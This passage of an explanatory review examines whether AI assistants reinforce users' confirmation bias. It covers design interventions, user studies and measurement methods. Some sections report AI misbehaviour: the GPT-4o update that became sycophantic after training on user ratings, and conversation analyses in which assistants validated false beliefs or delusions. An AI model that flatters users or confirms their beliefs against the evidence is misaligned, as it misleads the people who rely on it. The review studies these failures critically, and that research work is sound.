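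Wu and colleagues tested ConSearcher with 27 participants recruited at a university, who each used three tools for 30 to 40 minutes per tool. When participants described what they had learned, they made an average of 6.48 meaningful points after using ConSearcher and 5.19 after using a plain assistant that summarised the same community's posts. They also felt more engaged with ConSearcher (5.62 against 4.97 out of 7), but weren't significantly more satisfied with the information.

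The study did not measure bias. It counted a point as meaningful only if participants related it to their own situation, which favours a tool that tailors its answers to them. Participants using that tool also clicked fewer links to the original posts, an average of 2.67 compared with 5.67 for the plain assistant, so they could have learned more while checking less of what they learned.

Selective exposure can return if users choose which characters to consult. Participants talked to 2.3 characters on average. A parent who blames sugar, for example, might pick two other parents who agree. Five participants struggled to decide which character suited their question, and some found the personal details distracting or trusted the characters less than real people. The characters can also give a false impression of how common a view is, because one character can represent a group of five comments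 or a group of fifty.

In a multi-agent debate, several models, or copies of one model, argue with each other, and the user reads the exchange or a summary. Wu and colleagues cite a tool by Zhang and colleagues in which five agents with different personas discussed a controversial topic. The tool helped users engage with viewpoints they had not expected.

Whether a debate also makes answers more accurate depends on how independent the agents' errors are. If three agents are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and err independently, the majority answer is right 78% of the time. But agents that run on the same model and read the same web pages will tend to make the same mistakes, so their majority answer may be right little more than 70% of the time. Giving them different names and backgrounds could still make them seem like independent sources.

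### An assistant that argues the other side

An assistant can also challenge the user's own view instead of presenting several. Hall and Hart tested this in a 2026 experiment that Lee describes. They asked 438 people to choose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default settings.

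People who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages, and explained their thinking in more depth. But those who talked to the validating chatbot enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

People's feeling that they have learned something is weak evidence that they have, and they may write more just to defend themselves. Other experiments provide better evidence that disagreement has an effect. Sharma, Liao and Xiao found that an opposing assistant made essays less one-sided, and Rathje and colleagues found that disagreeable chatbots made people less certain. Neither result shows that people's views became more accurate.

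An assistant that always objects is as uninformative as one that always agrees, because both base their replies on the user's position and not on the evidence. If a parent rightly doubted that sugar causes hyperactivity, an assistant that always objects would argue that it does. In the number puzzle, too, examples chosen to contradict people's guesses were less helpful than random ones. An assistant could limit this problem by objecting only when the evidence warrants it and saying how strong that evidence is. However, users would still prefer agreement, and they can switch to a more pleasant product.

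### When balance misleads

Giving both sides equal space misleads people when the evidence is unequal, a problem known as false balance. Suppose that ten independent trials tested whether sugar makes children hyperactive, that eight found no effect and two found an effect, and that each trial had an 80% chance of reaching the right answer. Each result then multiplies the odds in favour of its conclusion by 0.8/0.2, or four. The two trials that found an effect cancel out two that didn't, leaving six, so someone who started with even odds should end up at 4⁶ to 1, or 4,096 to 1, against an effect.

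The table shows what a reader would conclude from each of four replies if they took the trials in that reply as a fair sample.

| Trials in the reply | Odds that sugar has no effect |
|---|---|
| All ten | 4,096 to 1 |
| Two that found no effect | 16 to 1 |
| Two on each side | 1 to 1 |
| Two that found an effect | 1 to 16 |

The balanced reply is six steps from the right conclusion, where each step is a factor of four. The reply that supports the parent's belief is eight steps away, so the balanced reply does three quarters as much damage. The one-sided reply that favors the evidence is closer than either, at four steps. A better reply would say that eight of the ten trials found no effect and, if possible, explain why the other two might have differed. It would present the parent's view as a common impression with an understandable cause, not as one side of a scientific debate.

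Personas can produce the same error less visibly. If a parent and a teacher describe children becoming hyperactive after eating sweets, and a paediatrician cites the trials, the user hears two of the three personas support the wrong answer. The broader replies that Leung and Urminsky tested carry a similar risk.

Now suppose the parent asks whether the government should tax sugary drinks. The answer depends partly on facts, such as how much a tax changes what people buy and which households pay most, and the assistant should weigh the evidence on these as it would for hyperactivity. But two people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the tax. One may think the state shouldn't use prices to change what adults drink, while the other gives more weight to preventing disease in children.

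Trials cannot settle that disagreement, so the assistant should give the best reasons for each position and say which facts would matter to each. Roughly equal space is sensible here, because otherwise the assistant would be ranking people's values for them. It still has to choose which positions to include. Presenting only "for" and "against" would leave out someone who supports the tax only if the money goes to poorer families.

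A test of even-handedness therefore suits some questions better than others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. Even-handedness is a reasonable goal for the tax dispute, but a model that treated the two answers about hyperactivity even-handedly would mislead the parent.

### Changing the order, and steering users

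An assistant can also change which evidence it shows or the order it shows it in. The best evidence that such a change improves people's judgement comes from the number puzzle, where showing random examples worked. When searching the web, an assistant could run an extra search that leaves out the user's opinion and use its results alongside those for the original wording. But web pages are not a random sample of the truth, so this could replace the user's slant with the web's.

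Shuffling the order of the arguments is easier, but it does less for each person. It keeps an assistant from pushing a whole population in one direction without making any individual less biased. Suppose whichever argument comes first gains five points of support on a 100-point scale. If half of the users see the case for a tax first and half see the case against it, the effects cancel out in the average, but each user's opinion is still five points from where it would otherwise have been.

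Some researchers would go further and use such effects to improve judgement. Pareek and colleagues cite the question-style explanations that helped people spot faulty logic, as well as a system that used anchoring to increase people's trust in AI. The argument is that people will keep relying on mental shortcuts, so designers might as well make those shortcuts lead to useful conclusions. For example, an assistant could open with the results of the sugar trials, so that even a parent who stops after two sentences gets an accurate impression. This requires no effort or training from the user.

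The objection is that steering of this kind infringes people's autonomy. Users can't weigh an influence they don't notice the way they would weigh an argument, and they may reach the right belief for a reason they would reject. Someone also has to decide what counts as better judgement. A company that knows which opening sentence makes people more accurate could also use that knowledge to sell them something.

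Supporters of steering reply that every presentation has some order and wording, and that if designers don't choose them, the model's training will, which leaves the user no freer. Supporters are right about order, but that doesn't make every order equally acceptable. Most users would probably accept an assistant openly putting the strongest evidence first, but it could hardly admit to mentioning an irrelevant high number to raise their estimate.

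Anchoring people to trust an AI is harder to defend than putting good evidence first, because anchoring raises trust whether or not the system is reliable. An assistant can often avoid choosing a frame by giving both versions, such as "90 of 100 patients survive and 10 die". Steering people towards an answer is also easier to justify when the answer is well supported. The sugar trials provide such an answer on hyperactivity, but on the values behind the tax, an anchor would only move people towards the designer's opinion.

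## Does prompting users to check and question reduce bias?

Prompting users can make them search more widely and accept fewer wrong answers, at least within one session, but there is little evidence that it makes their beliefs less biased. Warning icons and source links seem to have almost no effect on their own. Checking tools help the people who use them, but those may not be the people who need them most. Short lessons in humility have changed how people describe themselves but not how they search.

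People can ignore a nudge, such as a warning icon or a "check this answer" button. A boost teaches or strengthens reasoning skills, so its effect should last after the intervention ends. A compulsory wait is neither, because users can't skip it and needn't learn anything from it.

*Searching for the Whole Truth* (Rieger, Bredius and colleagues, 2023) argued that designers of search tools should move from nudges to boosts. Some nudges had led people to explore less or feel censored, and users couldn't always tell when the software had applied a nudge to the wrong results. Boosts also avoid much of the dispute over whether steering people infringes their autonomy.

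### Can people spot a bad answer?

Prompting people to check answers more carefully helps only if they can recognise problems. *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (Łajewska, Balog and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they can by asking online workers to rate ten answers each. The answers were based on summaries by GPT-3.5, an early model, with flaws deliberately added to some of them.

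In one study, 96 workers saw true or false answers, with or without a source. One false answer recommended a part of Spain for its Malbec, a wine that isn't made there. Workers could open the links, but a missing or irrelevant source did not lower their confidence, and they rated false answers about as highly as true ones. (The published analysis does give p = 0.014 for the effect of real errors on rated correctness. With 960 ratings, that would mean the errors explained about 0.5% of the variation.)

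People were better at noticing when answers were one-sided. Another 27 workers saw answers that covered several views equally, mentioned several but developed only one, or gave a single view. They rated the one-sided answers as less diverse and less balanced, with small to medium effects.

However, Łajewska and colleagues asked workers directly about diversity and balance, made the flaws easy to detect, and did not match the answers to the workers' own opinions. Sharma, Liao and Xiao, and later Rathje and colleagues, gave people answers slanted towards their own views, and most did not notice the slant. So someone who notices that an answer about Watergate gives only one side may still miss the same flaw in an answer they agree with.

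### Warnings, links and checking tools

Links to sources made no difference to people's queries in the experiment by Sharma, Liao and Xiao. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance (accepting wrong AI answers) only when checking was easier than doing the task without help. Checking a link rarely meets that condition if it means reading a long article to confirm one sentence.

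Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, compared a warning with tools that check the assistant's answers. They told 477 people that they were testing a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and received a false answer, for example that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. The assistant was either more or less conversational. It came with no checking option, a small icon warning of possible errors, an optional button for checking the answer, or a checking button that people had to press.

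People found the false answers more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and lack human judgement. A conversational style may make people less cautious by making them forget that they are dealing with a machine.

The icon alone did not reduce trust. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and that nearly half pressed it when it was optional. Those who chose to press it may have been more suspicious to begin with. The results from the group required to press it are better evidence, because everyone in that group went through the check.

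The main outcome was how credible people found the answer immediately after a single exchange, which is closer to stated trust than to lasting belief. Every answer was false, so a tool that made people distrust everything would have looked as good as one that helped them tell true answers from false ones.

*The Decision to Verify* avoids that problem because its chatbot, based on GPT-4.1, was right on three of six questions. The 199 participants had a web search button next to the chat and could use any other source, while a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Checking was mostly a personal habit, as 82 people opened ordinary web pages on all six questions and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, and they were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

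Visiting more web pages did not make answers more accurate either. This is partly because the researchers chose the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading answers in search results, so someone who searched the web could easily find the same mistake and take it as confirmation. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but any given person did no better on the questions where they used such tools more, so the difference may have more to do with the people than with the tools.

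General suspicion did not help much. Participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones, and did slightly worse overall. Most assistants are right more than half of the time, so if a permanent notice that "AI can make mistakes" did make users more suspicious, it could do more harm than good by leading them to reject correct answers.

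The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with a warm chatbot, which used emojis and enthusiastic phrases, as with a neutral one (p = 0.03). The researchers detected no effect of warmth on accuracy, however.

Search engines can also put warnings on results that agree with the user, or hide those results until the user clicks. This reduced confirmation bias in earlier experiments. But *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics* (2024) concludes that hiding results has risks and unclear benefits, and recommends strengthening people's skills instead. An assistant that hid evidence supporting the user's view would also need to know what that view is.

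### Making people wait or answer first

Cognitive forcing interrupts people as they make a decision, so that they have to think before accepting a suggestion. The idea comes from medicine, which uses checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 online workers. Each worker saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of which were wrong.

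The experiment tested three forms of cognitive forcing. Some people had to click to see the suggestion, some made their own choice first and could then revise it, and some waited 30 seconds while the software supposedly processed the picture. As a group, these methods made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than showing the suggestion and an explanation right away. People still followed some suggestions that were worse than what they would have chosen alone. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions.

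Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* reports that three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, having physicians give their own diagnosis before seeing the language model's had no clear benefit.

Forcing can fail because the assistant is usually right. Suppose a forcing step leads people to reject 20 in every 100 wrong answers they would have accepted, but also 5 in every 100 right ones. If they find the right answer whenever they reject a wrong one, the step corrects as many answers as it spoils when the assistant is right 80% of the time. At 90%, it corrects 2 answers in every 100 and spoils 4.5. Forcing therefore makes more sense for questions the assistant often gets wrong.

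*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing with 214 participants who used generative AI for writing tasks. The AI first produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered short questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

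The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. But users thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so choosing between the two by user ratings would mean picking the less effective one. A question about assumptions would also suit a loaded query such as "Why is renewable energy inefficient?", though Ghosh and colleagues studied plans for writing, not searches.

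Delaying a chatbot's answer to give people time to think may also make them less likely to ask a follow-up question. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analysed 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a website where visitors compare chatbots. When the first answer took about 2.7 times as long, the share of people who asked a second question fell by about two percentage points. If the same relationship held for longer waits, increasing the wait from three seconds to 30 would lower that share by four to five points. Thirty seconds of reflection might improve people's judgement of the first answer, but those who then leave would not go on to ask for the other side.

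### Questions from the assistant

In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts*, Singh, Guan and Rieh (2025) tried questions that encourage people to reflect on their own thinking. Forty students spent up to 25 minutes using Perplexity, an AI search tool, to research how AI affects education. Half received occasional prompts, such as "What perspectives might you be missing from your current understanding?"

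| Measure | With prompts | Without prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics covered | 4.9 | 2.6 | 0.006 |
| Queries | 6.2 | 4.3 | 0.053 |
| Critical queries | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.100 |
| Sources opened | 3.8 | 2.8 | 0.144 |
| Pursued an idea with follow-up questions | 80% | 50% | 0.047 |

The students with prompts covered nearly twice as many topics. This result is the most relevant to one-sided searching because Singh and colleagues counted the pros and cons of an issue as separate topics. The follow-up result is less certain, because Fisher's exact test, which suits groups this small, gives a p-value of about 0.10 for the same counts.

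Six of the 20 students without prompts stopped within ten minutes, compared with one of the 20 who received them. One student without prompts saw no reason to doubt the answers because "it lined up with some of the bias I already had". But students who received prompts were not significantly more likely to say that the session had challenged a strong belief or revealed a misconception.

A researcher watched each student's screen over Zoom and sent the prompt about missing perspectives when the student seemed stuck on one viewpoint. Existing software can't reliably detect this, so an automatic version would probably interrupt at worse moments. Even with a person choosing the timing, some students ignored prompts that arrived while they were writing. When prompted to summarise what they had learned, one student asked Perplexity for a summary. Nobody checked whether students kept asking themselves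 such questions after the prompts stopped, which they would have to do for the prompts to count as a boost.

A Socratic chatbot asks a series of questions instead of pointing out flaws in the user's reasoning. In the pilot for *Critical Inker* (2026), four people received such questions about an essay they had written, while three others saw their essay's logical flaws highlighted. Those who got questions said they had thought more for themselves, but one complained that the chatbot had asked about something the next sentences already answered. Comments from seven people can help improve the design, but they can't show that it reduces bias.

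Some questions may even make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who answered an assistant's clarifying questions then spent less time reviewing its response, whether it was right or wrong, than people who were not asked such questions, who spent an average of 81 seconds. Perhaps answering the questions made people feel that the assistant had understood them and that its work needed less checking. Clarifying questions about what a user wants differ from questions about what the user might be missing.

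The best evidence that a question can change beliefs is still Leung and Urminsky's exercise, in which people imagined the opposite search before starting their own. It may have worked because it was specific to each person's search and came before they had read anything.

### Advice on writing prompts

Companies and schools often advise people to ask neutral questions or to ask for both sides of an issue. This advice is a boost if people remember it and a nudge if it only appears beside the text box.

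*Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions* (Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary results from a study that measured confirmation bias both in how people treated individual snippets of information and in their overall beliefs. The bias in people's beliefs remained strong, and neither working with an AI nor guidance on prompting changed it significantly, though the results don't rule out a modest benefit. The AI alone identified credible information better than the human groups did, so the difficulty may lie in getting people to use good information once they have it.

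There is better evidence that careful wording changes what assistants do. Dubois and colleagues found this with neutral questions, and Xiao and Yu found it, for some models, with an instruction to look for counter-evidence. People who write such prompts should therefore often get better answers, but they have to suspect that they might be wrong before they write one, and then take the answer seriously. If a developer builds the instruction into the assistant, users no longer need that initial suspicion, but they still have to take the answer seriously.

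### Can people learn to be humbler searchers?

Intellectual humility is the awareness that one's knowledge is limited and one's beliefs may be wrong. People who have more of it tend to spend longer on opposing arguments, so in *From Potential to Practice*, Rieger, Bredius and colleagues (2024) tested whether a short exercise could produce the same behaviour. The "prime" version described humility and its benefits, the "remind" version was a questionnaire about people's own humility, and the "reinforce" version combined the two.

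A preliminary study with 240 people confirmed that all three raised self-reported humility on a seven-point scale. In the main experiment, 299 people with strong opinions searched for information on topics such as school uniforms or whether milk is healthy. The results page imitated an ordinary search engine and alternated between agreeing, opposing and neutral results.

| Exercise before the search | Change in self-reported humility | Clicks on agreeing results | Search time |
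|---|---|---|---|
| None | not measured | 33% | 303 seconds |
| Unrelated questionnaire | +0.01 | 37% | 349 seconds |
| Prime | +0.33 | 38% | 319 seconds |
| Remind | +0.20 | 32% | 249 seconds |
| Reinforce | +0.37 | 38% | 280 seconds |

None of the exercises changed how people searched. The small differences in the last two columns could easily be due to chance, as could the differences in how many results people opened, how far down the page they went and how long they read.

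The experiment was a weak test of whether humility reduces confirmation bias, because there was hardly any bias to reduce. About a third of the results agreed with each person, so someone clicking at random would have chosen agreeing results about 33% of the time. Search time and the number of clicks had more room to improve but did not. The rise in humility may also have been partly superficial, since people who have just read about its benefits know which answers sound good.

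Rieger and colleagues suggest that people returned to their usual habits because the search page was familiar. They had planned to invite participants to later sessions but dropped the idea when the first session showed no effect. It is still unknown whether humility exercises work any better before a chat, where people have to write their own questions.

More practical knowledge may be more useful. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who said they were familiar with common AI terms did better when the chatbot was wrong, even though they checked no more often. They may have been better at judging what they read. The study did not randomly assign this knowledge, so it can't show that the knowledge improved their performance. It does give a reason to test lessons on how assistants work, ideally with a second session some weeks later.

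### The costs of friction

All of these methods take time, and people often choose an assistant to save time. *It makes you think* (2025) studied "provocations", short critical comments that appeared while people used AI to draw up shortlists. The extra reading and thinking conflicted with participants' wish to finish efficiently.

The time users spend checking for each error they catch depends heavily on how often the answers they check are wrong. Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches half of the errors present. If 5% of answers contain an error, users spend 80 minutes for each one they catch. If an assistant asks for checks only on questions where 30% of its answers are wrong, that falls to about 13 minutes. To do this, the assistant would need to judge which of its answers are likely to be wrong and which mistakes would be serious, but not whether the user is biased.

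People also stop responding to requests they see too often. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing methods made people more inclined to defer to a machine, and notes that physicians who see too many warnings stop reading them, a problem known as "alert fatigue". The experiments on assistants were too short to detect this, since Liao and Sundar's participants had a single exchange and the students who used Perplexity had one session. Very few people might still press a verification button by the hundredth answer, even though nearly half press it the first time.

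The benefits also vary between people. In the meal experiment, forcing helped people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, more than it helped others. The methods that failed in the psychiatric decisions worked especially badly for people with a low need for cognition. Optional tools also help unevenly, because people who already trust chatbots are the least likely to check them. A compulsory step reaches those people, but it can't ensure that they use the waiting time to think.

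## How can these effects be measured in assistants people already use?

Nobody seems to have measured whether assistants make people more biased in everyday use. Researchers have compared the answers different products give, tracked people's browsing, run an experiment on a news site and analysed real conversations. Each of these studies leaves out what people believed beforehand, what they would have done without the assistant, or both. A randomised experiment that also records participants' initial beliefs could provide both, and it could be about the size of experiments researchers have already run.

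### The missing comparison

Suppose a homeowner suspects that heat pumps don't work in cold weather. She asks an assistant about them for a week and ends up certain. The assistant has amplified her bias only if she would have been less certain without it, perhaps after using a search engine or talking to a plumber. For any person i, the amplification is

Aᵢ = Bᵢ(assistant) − Bᵢ(otherwise)

where B is a measure of bias, such as confirmatory querying. Only one of the two terms ever happens. Statisticians call the other one the counterfactual. The company's logs contain the homeowner's questions and the replies, but not the week she would have had otherwise, and they show what she believed only if she happened to mention it.

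Comparing people who use assistants with people who don't doesn't isolate the assistant's effect, because people choose whether to use one and what to use it for. Researchers also have to decide what to compare assistants with, because search engines now write summaries too. Google put one above its results for 57.8% of the queries in *Answer Bubbles*.

The products also change while researchers are studying them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year of its launch, so a study that recorded only the name "GPT-4o" could have mixed several versions. Because of memory, two people who type the same question may get different replies, and a researcher who tests a new account may see neither. Companies own most of the data that could help, and they decide who may study it and how long to keep it.

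The main methods fill different parts of the gap.

| Method | Does it record prior beliefs? | What does it compare with? | Is it everyday use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of a product | No, it has no users | Other products or other wordings | No |
| Browsing panel | Not unless it adds a survey | People who haven't adopted an assistant yet | Yes |
| Randomised field experiment | Not unless it adds a survey | A group chosen by chance | Yes |
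| Analysis of real conversations | Only when users mention them | Usually nothing | Yes |
| Survey before and after use | Yes | A control group, if there is one | Usually not |

### Audits

In an audit, researchers send the same questions to several products and compare the replies. *Answer Bubbles* used 1,000 real Google searches on each of 11 topics to compare GPT-4o-mini (with and without web search), Google's AI Overviews, ordinary Google results and a Perplexity search tool.

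GPT-4o-mini with search drew on rather different websites from Google. About 40 of their 100 most-cited sites were the same. The reported overlap is 25% because it divides the number of shared sites by the number of distinct sites across both lists.

Replies based on a search also contained fewer cautious words. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the text when GPT-4o-mini answered from memory, 1.5% when it searched and 1.0% in AI Overviews. Confident words such as "always" became rarer too, at 1.0%, 0.7% and 0.5% respectively, so the balance between the two shifted only a little. *Answer Bubbles* nevertheless describes the change as losing caution while keeping confidence. Google's summaries took much less from Reddit and other forums than from the other sources they cited, so a reader who looked only at the links would overestimate how varied the summary was.

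A larger audit, *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), analysed 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025. AI search gave less varied answers than traditional search in every category of information. It also linked to fewer highly credible sources and more low-credibility ones.

These audits show what the systems returned, but not whether the replies followed a user's opinion. *Answer Bubbles* used queries that people typed into a search engine around 2018, and sent them from a single location without any user history. It also accessed GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's developer API, which may not behave like ChatGPT.

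An audit for confirmation bias would send an assistant two versions of each question, such as one from someone who thinks heat pumps fail in frost and one from someone who thinks they work well. It would repeat both versions many times, with and without stored memories, and measure how much the replies differed. If they hardly differed, the replies would be unlikely to amplify the bias, though people could still ask one-sided questions and get one-sided material. If they differed a lot, researchers would still need to find out how readers interpreted them.

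### Browsing panels

A browsing panel is a group of people who let a company or research team record which websites they visit. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) used a large American panel to study how people's browsing changed when they started using an assistant. It counted people as adopters after three straight weeks of use, and found 4,394 who started between August 2023 and January 2024.

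Their method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose adopters visited 30 different websites a week before they started and 36 afterwards. Over the same weeks, people who had not yet started went from 28 to 31. The estimated effect is

(36 − 30) − (31 − 28) = 3

extra websites a week. Comparing each group with its own past removes lasting differences between the groups, such as adopters being keener browsers. Subtracting the other group's change removes whatever affected everyone, such as an election. Because people adopted at different times, Gholami and colleagues could make this comparison around many different weeks.

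The calculation is only right if adopters, without the assistant, would have changed by the same amount as non-adopters, an assumption called parallel trends. Researchers can check whether the two groups changed by similar amounts before adoption, and here they roughly did. But this check doesn't rule out other changes in the same week as adoption. Our homeowner may have started using an assistant because she had begun planning a new heating system, in which case she would have visited more websites that week anyway.

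Gholami and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. They found that people visited more websites after adopting an assistant, and that this increase shrank over time but lasted several weeks. Visits to search engines rose briefly and then declined, though those estimates are noisy. They present these results as changes around the time of adoption, not as proof of the assistants' effects.

A smaller panel in the same study shows how much the task can affect such comparisons. In sessions with a search engine but no chatbot, people visited an average of 17.2 websites if an AI Overview appeared and 12.1 if none did. AI Overviews probably didn't cause all of this difference, because Google tends to show them for complicated questions, which take more browsing with or without one. In a model that also adjusted for the person, session length and kinds of query, the difference was 1.7 websites.

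A change made by a company can provide a better comparison, because users don't choose when it happens. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) studied ChatGPT's expansion on 5 February 2025, with households that used Google's Gemini as one comparison group. ChatGPT use rose over the following 25 weeks without a detectable fall in conventional searches. Studying the company's change avoids the problem of the homeowner's timing, but anything else that affected ChatGPT and Gemini users differently in those months could still distort the result.

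The number of websites is also a poor measure of bias, since the homeowner could visit 20 sites that all say heat pumps fail in frost. The smaller panel could support a much better measure. Its 226 participants had installed browser software that saved their search queries and full chatbot conversations. If they had also answered a short survey about their opinions, researchers could have calculated confirmatory querying for the same people with both tools, in everyday use. People's choice of which tool to use for which question would still have affected the comparison.

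### Experiments with real readers

Random assignment removes self-selection because chance decides who gets the assistant. The best example from a live service is *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, an experiment with 37,561 readers of *The Washington Post*. For 38 days in October and November 2024, some readers who searched the newspaper's site saw the usual list of articles. Others saw an AI answer above the list, with links to up to five articles.

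With the AI answers, readers' consumption was spread over the equivalent of 5.55 equally popular topics instead of 4.58, and the ten most popular topics made up 36.7% of consumption instead of 40.7%. Readers also had more in common, as the share who encountered any of the most widely read topics rose from 37% to 55%.

However, the study counts an AI answer as consumed when it appears on the screen, whether or not anyone reads it. When the researchers counted only the articles people opened, individual readers' attention was no more spread out than before, and the share who reached the widely read topics was 35.1% with AI answers and 36.9% without. Readers still opened articles on somewhat less popular topics. In the experiment, AI answers put a wider range of topics in front of people, but it is less clear how much of that range they read about.

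The live-events experiment in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* suggests the opposite. Its 362 participants searched a copy of Ticketmaster's New York listings, so it was not a field experiment, but they had a real incentive because one in 20 could win a ticket to the event they chose or a cash prize. People with only a chat assistant searched an average of 1.10 of the catalogue's three broad categories (music, sports, and arts and theatre), compared with 1.87 for people with filters and 1.62 for people with both. Chat users also made more searches for things that weren't in the catalogue.

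The two results may be compatible. The newspaper added an AI answer to a list, while the chat assistant replaced the menu, and the harm was much smaller when people had both the assistant and the menu. One experiment also counted what appeared on the screen, while the other counted what people asked for. Counting what people asked for is slightly unfair to chat, because someone using filters can explore a new category with one click, but a chat user has to write another message.

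Neither experiment recorded what people believed. A reader who opens articles on five topics may choose the article that agrees with their views on each one. A newspaper could test this by asking a random sample of readers for their views on a few issues before the experiment, then classifying the stance of the articles they opened and the AI answers they saw. The newspaper already controls who sees the AI answers, so the survey would be the main addition.

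### Real conversations

Companies can study conversations on a scale that outside researchers can't match. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest. To protect users' privacy, the software grouped similar conversations and the researchers read summaries of the groups.

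The study looked for "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs. This potential was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 conversations daily. Most commonly, the assistant validated what the user already thought, and outright fabrication was rare. In most groups of conversations with moderate or severe potential, the distortion grew as the conversation went on, because users built on each confirmation.

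The 0.076% figure covers only severe cases, such as an assistant confirming a delusion about a government plot, so it is not an estimate of how common confirmation bias is. Flattering the user or letting a small factual error pass counts as mild, and validating a questionable belief or giving biased information counts as moderate. The homeowner's week of one-sided answers would probably count as mild or moderate.

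The study also examined each conversation separately, so it couldn't track what people believed or did afterwards. It didn't compare their conversations with what happened when the same people used another source of information. Someone who believes in a plot might have found just as much confirmation on an internet forum. Classifier errors can also affect the results, especially for problems this rare.

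Trends are even harder to interpret. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe problems rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't determine why. The assistant may have become worse, or users may have become more willing to confide in it. Fewer people may also have been leaving ratings to complain about simple failures, which would have made troubling conversations a larger share of the rated ones.

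### When users like the problem

In April 2025, OpenAI tried out an update to GPT-4o on real users, a kind of trial most outside researchers can't run, but still missed that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

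The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests gave generally good results. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing the results with the old version, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the favourable results and later called this the wrong decision.

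The A/B test may have accurately measured whether people liked the update. But Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to rate agreeable replies higher, so a model can improve its score by becoming more sycophantic. A larger test would only have measured the same preference more precisely. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company as saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use changes over time.

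The ratings in *Who's in Charge?* suggest that thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback can reveal mistakes users notice, but is poorly suited to detecting confirmation bias, which users mostly don't notice. Conversations in which users acted on the assistant's advice against their own values received fewer thumbs-up than average, partly because the classifier recognised many of these conversations by signs of regret. Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief received more thumbs-up than average, presumably because those users didn't know the belief was false.

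OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and agreeing to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good. These changes are sensible, but they assess the model's replies, not what users come to believe. An A/B test could also measure users' beliefs by asking some users in each group a few factual questions a week later.

### Surveys and deliberative polls

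Surveys before and after a conversation measure belief directly. For example, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) surveyed 4,088 people in the United States about policy proposals, such as giving every adult $1,000 a month. Three quarters of them then discussed the topic with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, while the rest talked to a model about travel. Afterwards everyone answered the questions again.

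The conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers shifted by an average of 0.94 points for general political questions and 1.30 points for questions about how chatbots should behave. Some of that shift is noise, because people rarely give the same answers twice, but the shifts were larger than in the travel group.

To judge whether the shifts were good or bad, Hewitt and colleagues compared them with the results of deliberative polls. In these polls, organisers survey a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced material, discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. The 65 proposals in the study came from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023.

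Across the proposals, the average shift after talking to a model tended to go in the same direction as the shift after deliberation. This association was statistically significant for both sets of questions but did not appear in the travel group.

But deliberation had reduced the spread of people's answers (the standard deviation) by 0.13 points, whereas conversations with the models increased it by 0.10 to 0.11. The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points after deliberation and hardly changed with the models. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one possible reason but did not test for it. The increase in spread wasn't significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07), so it might have little to do with what people discussed.

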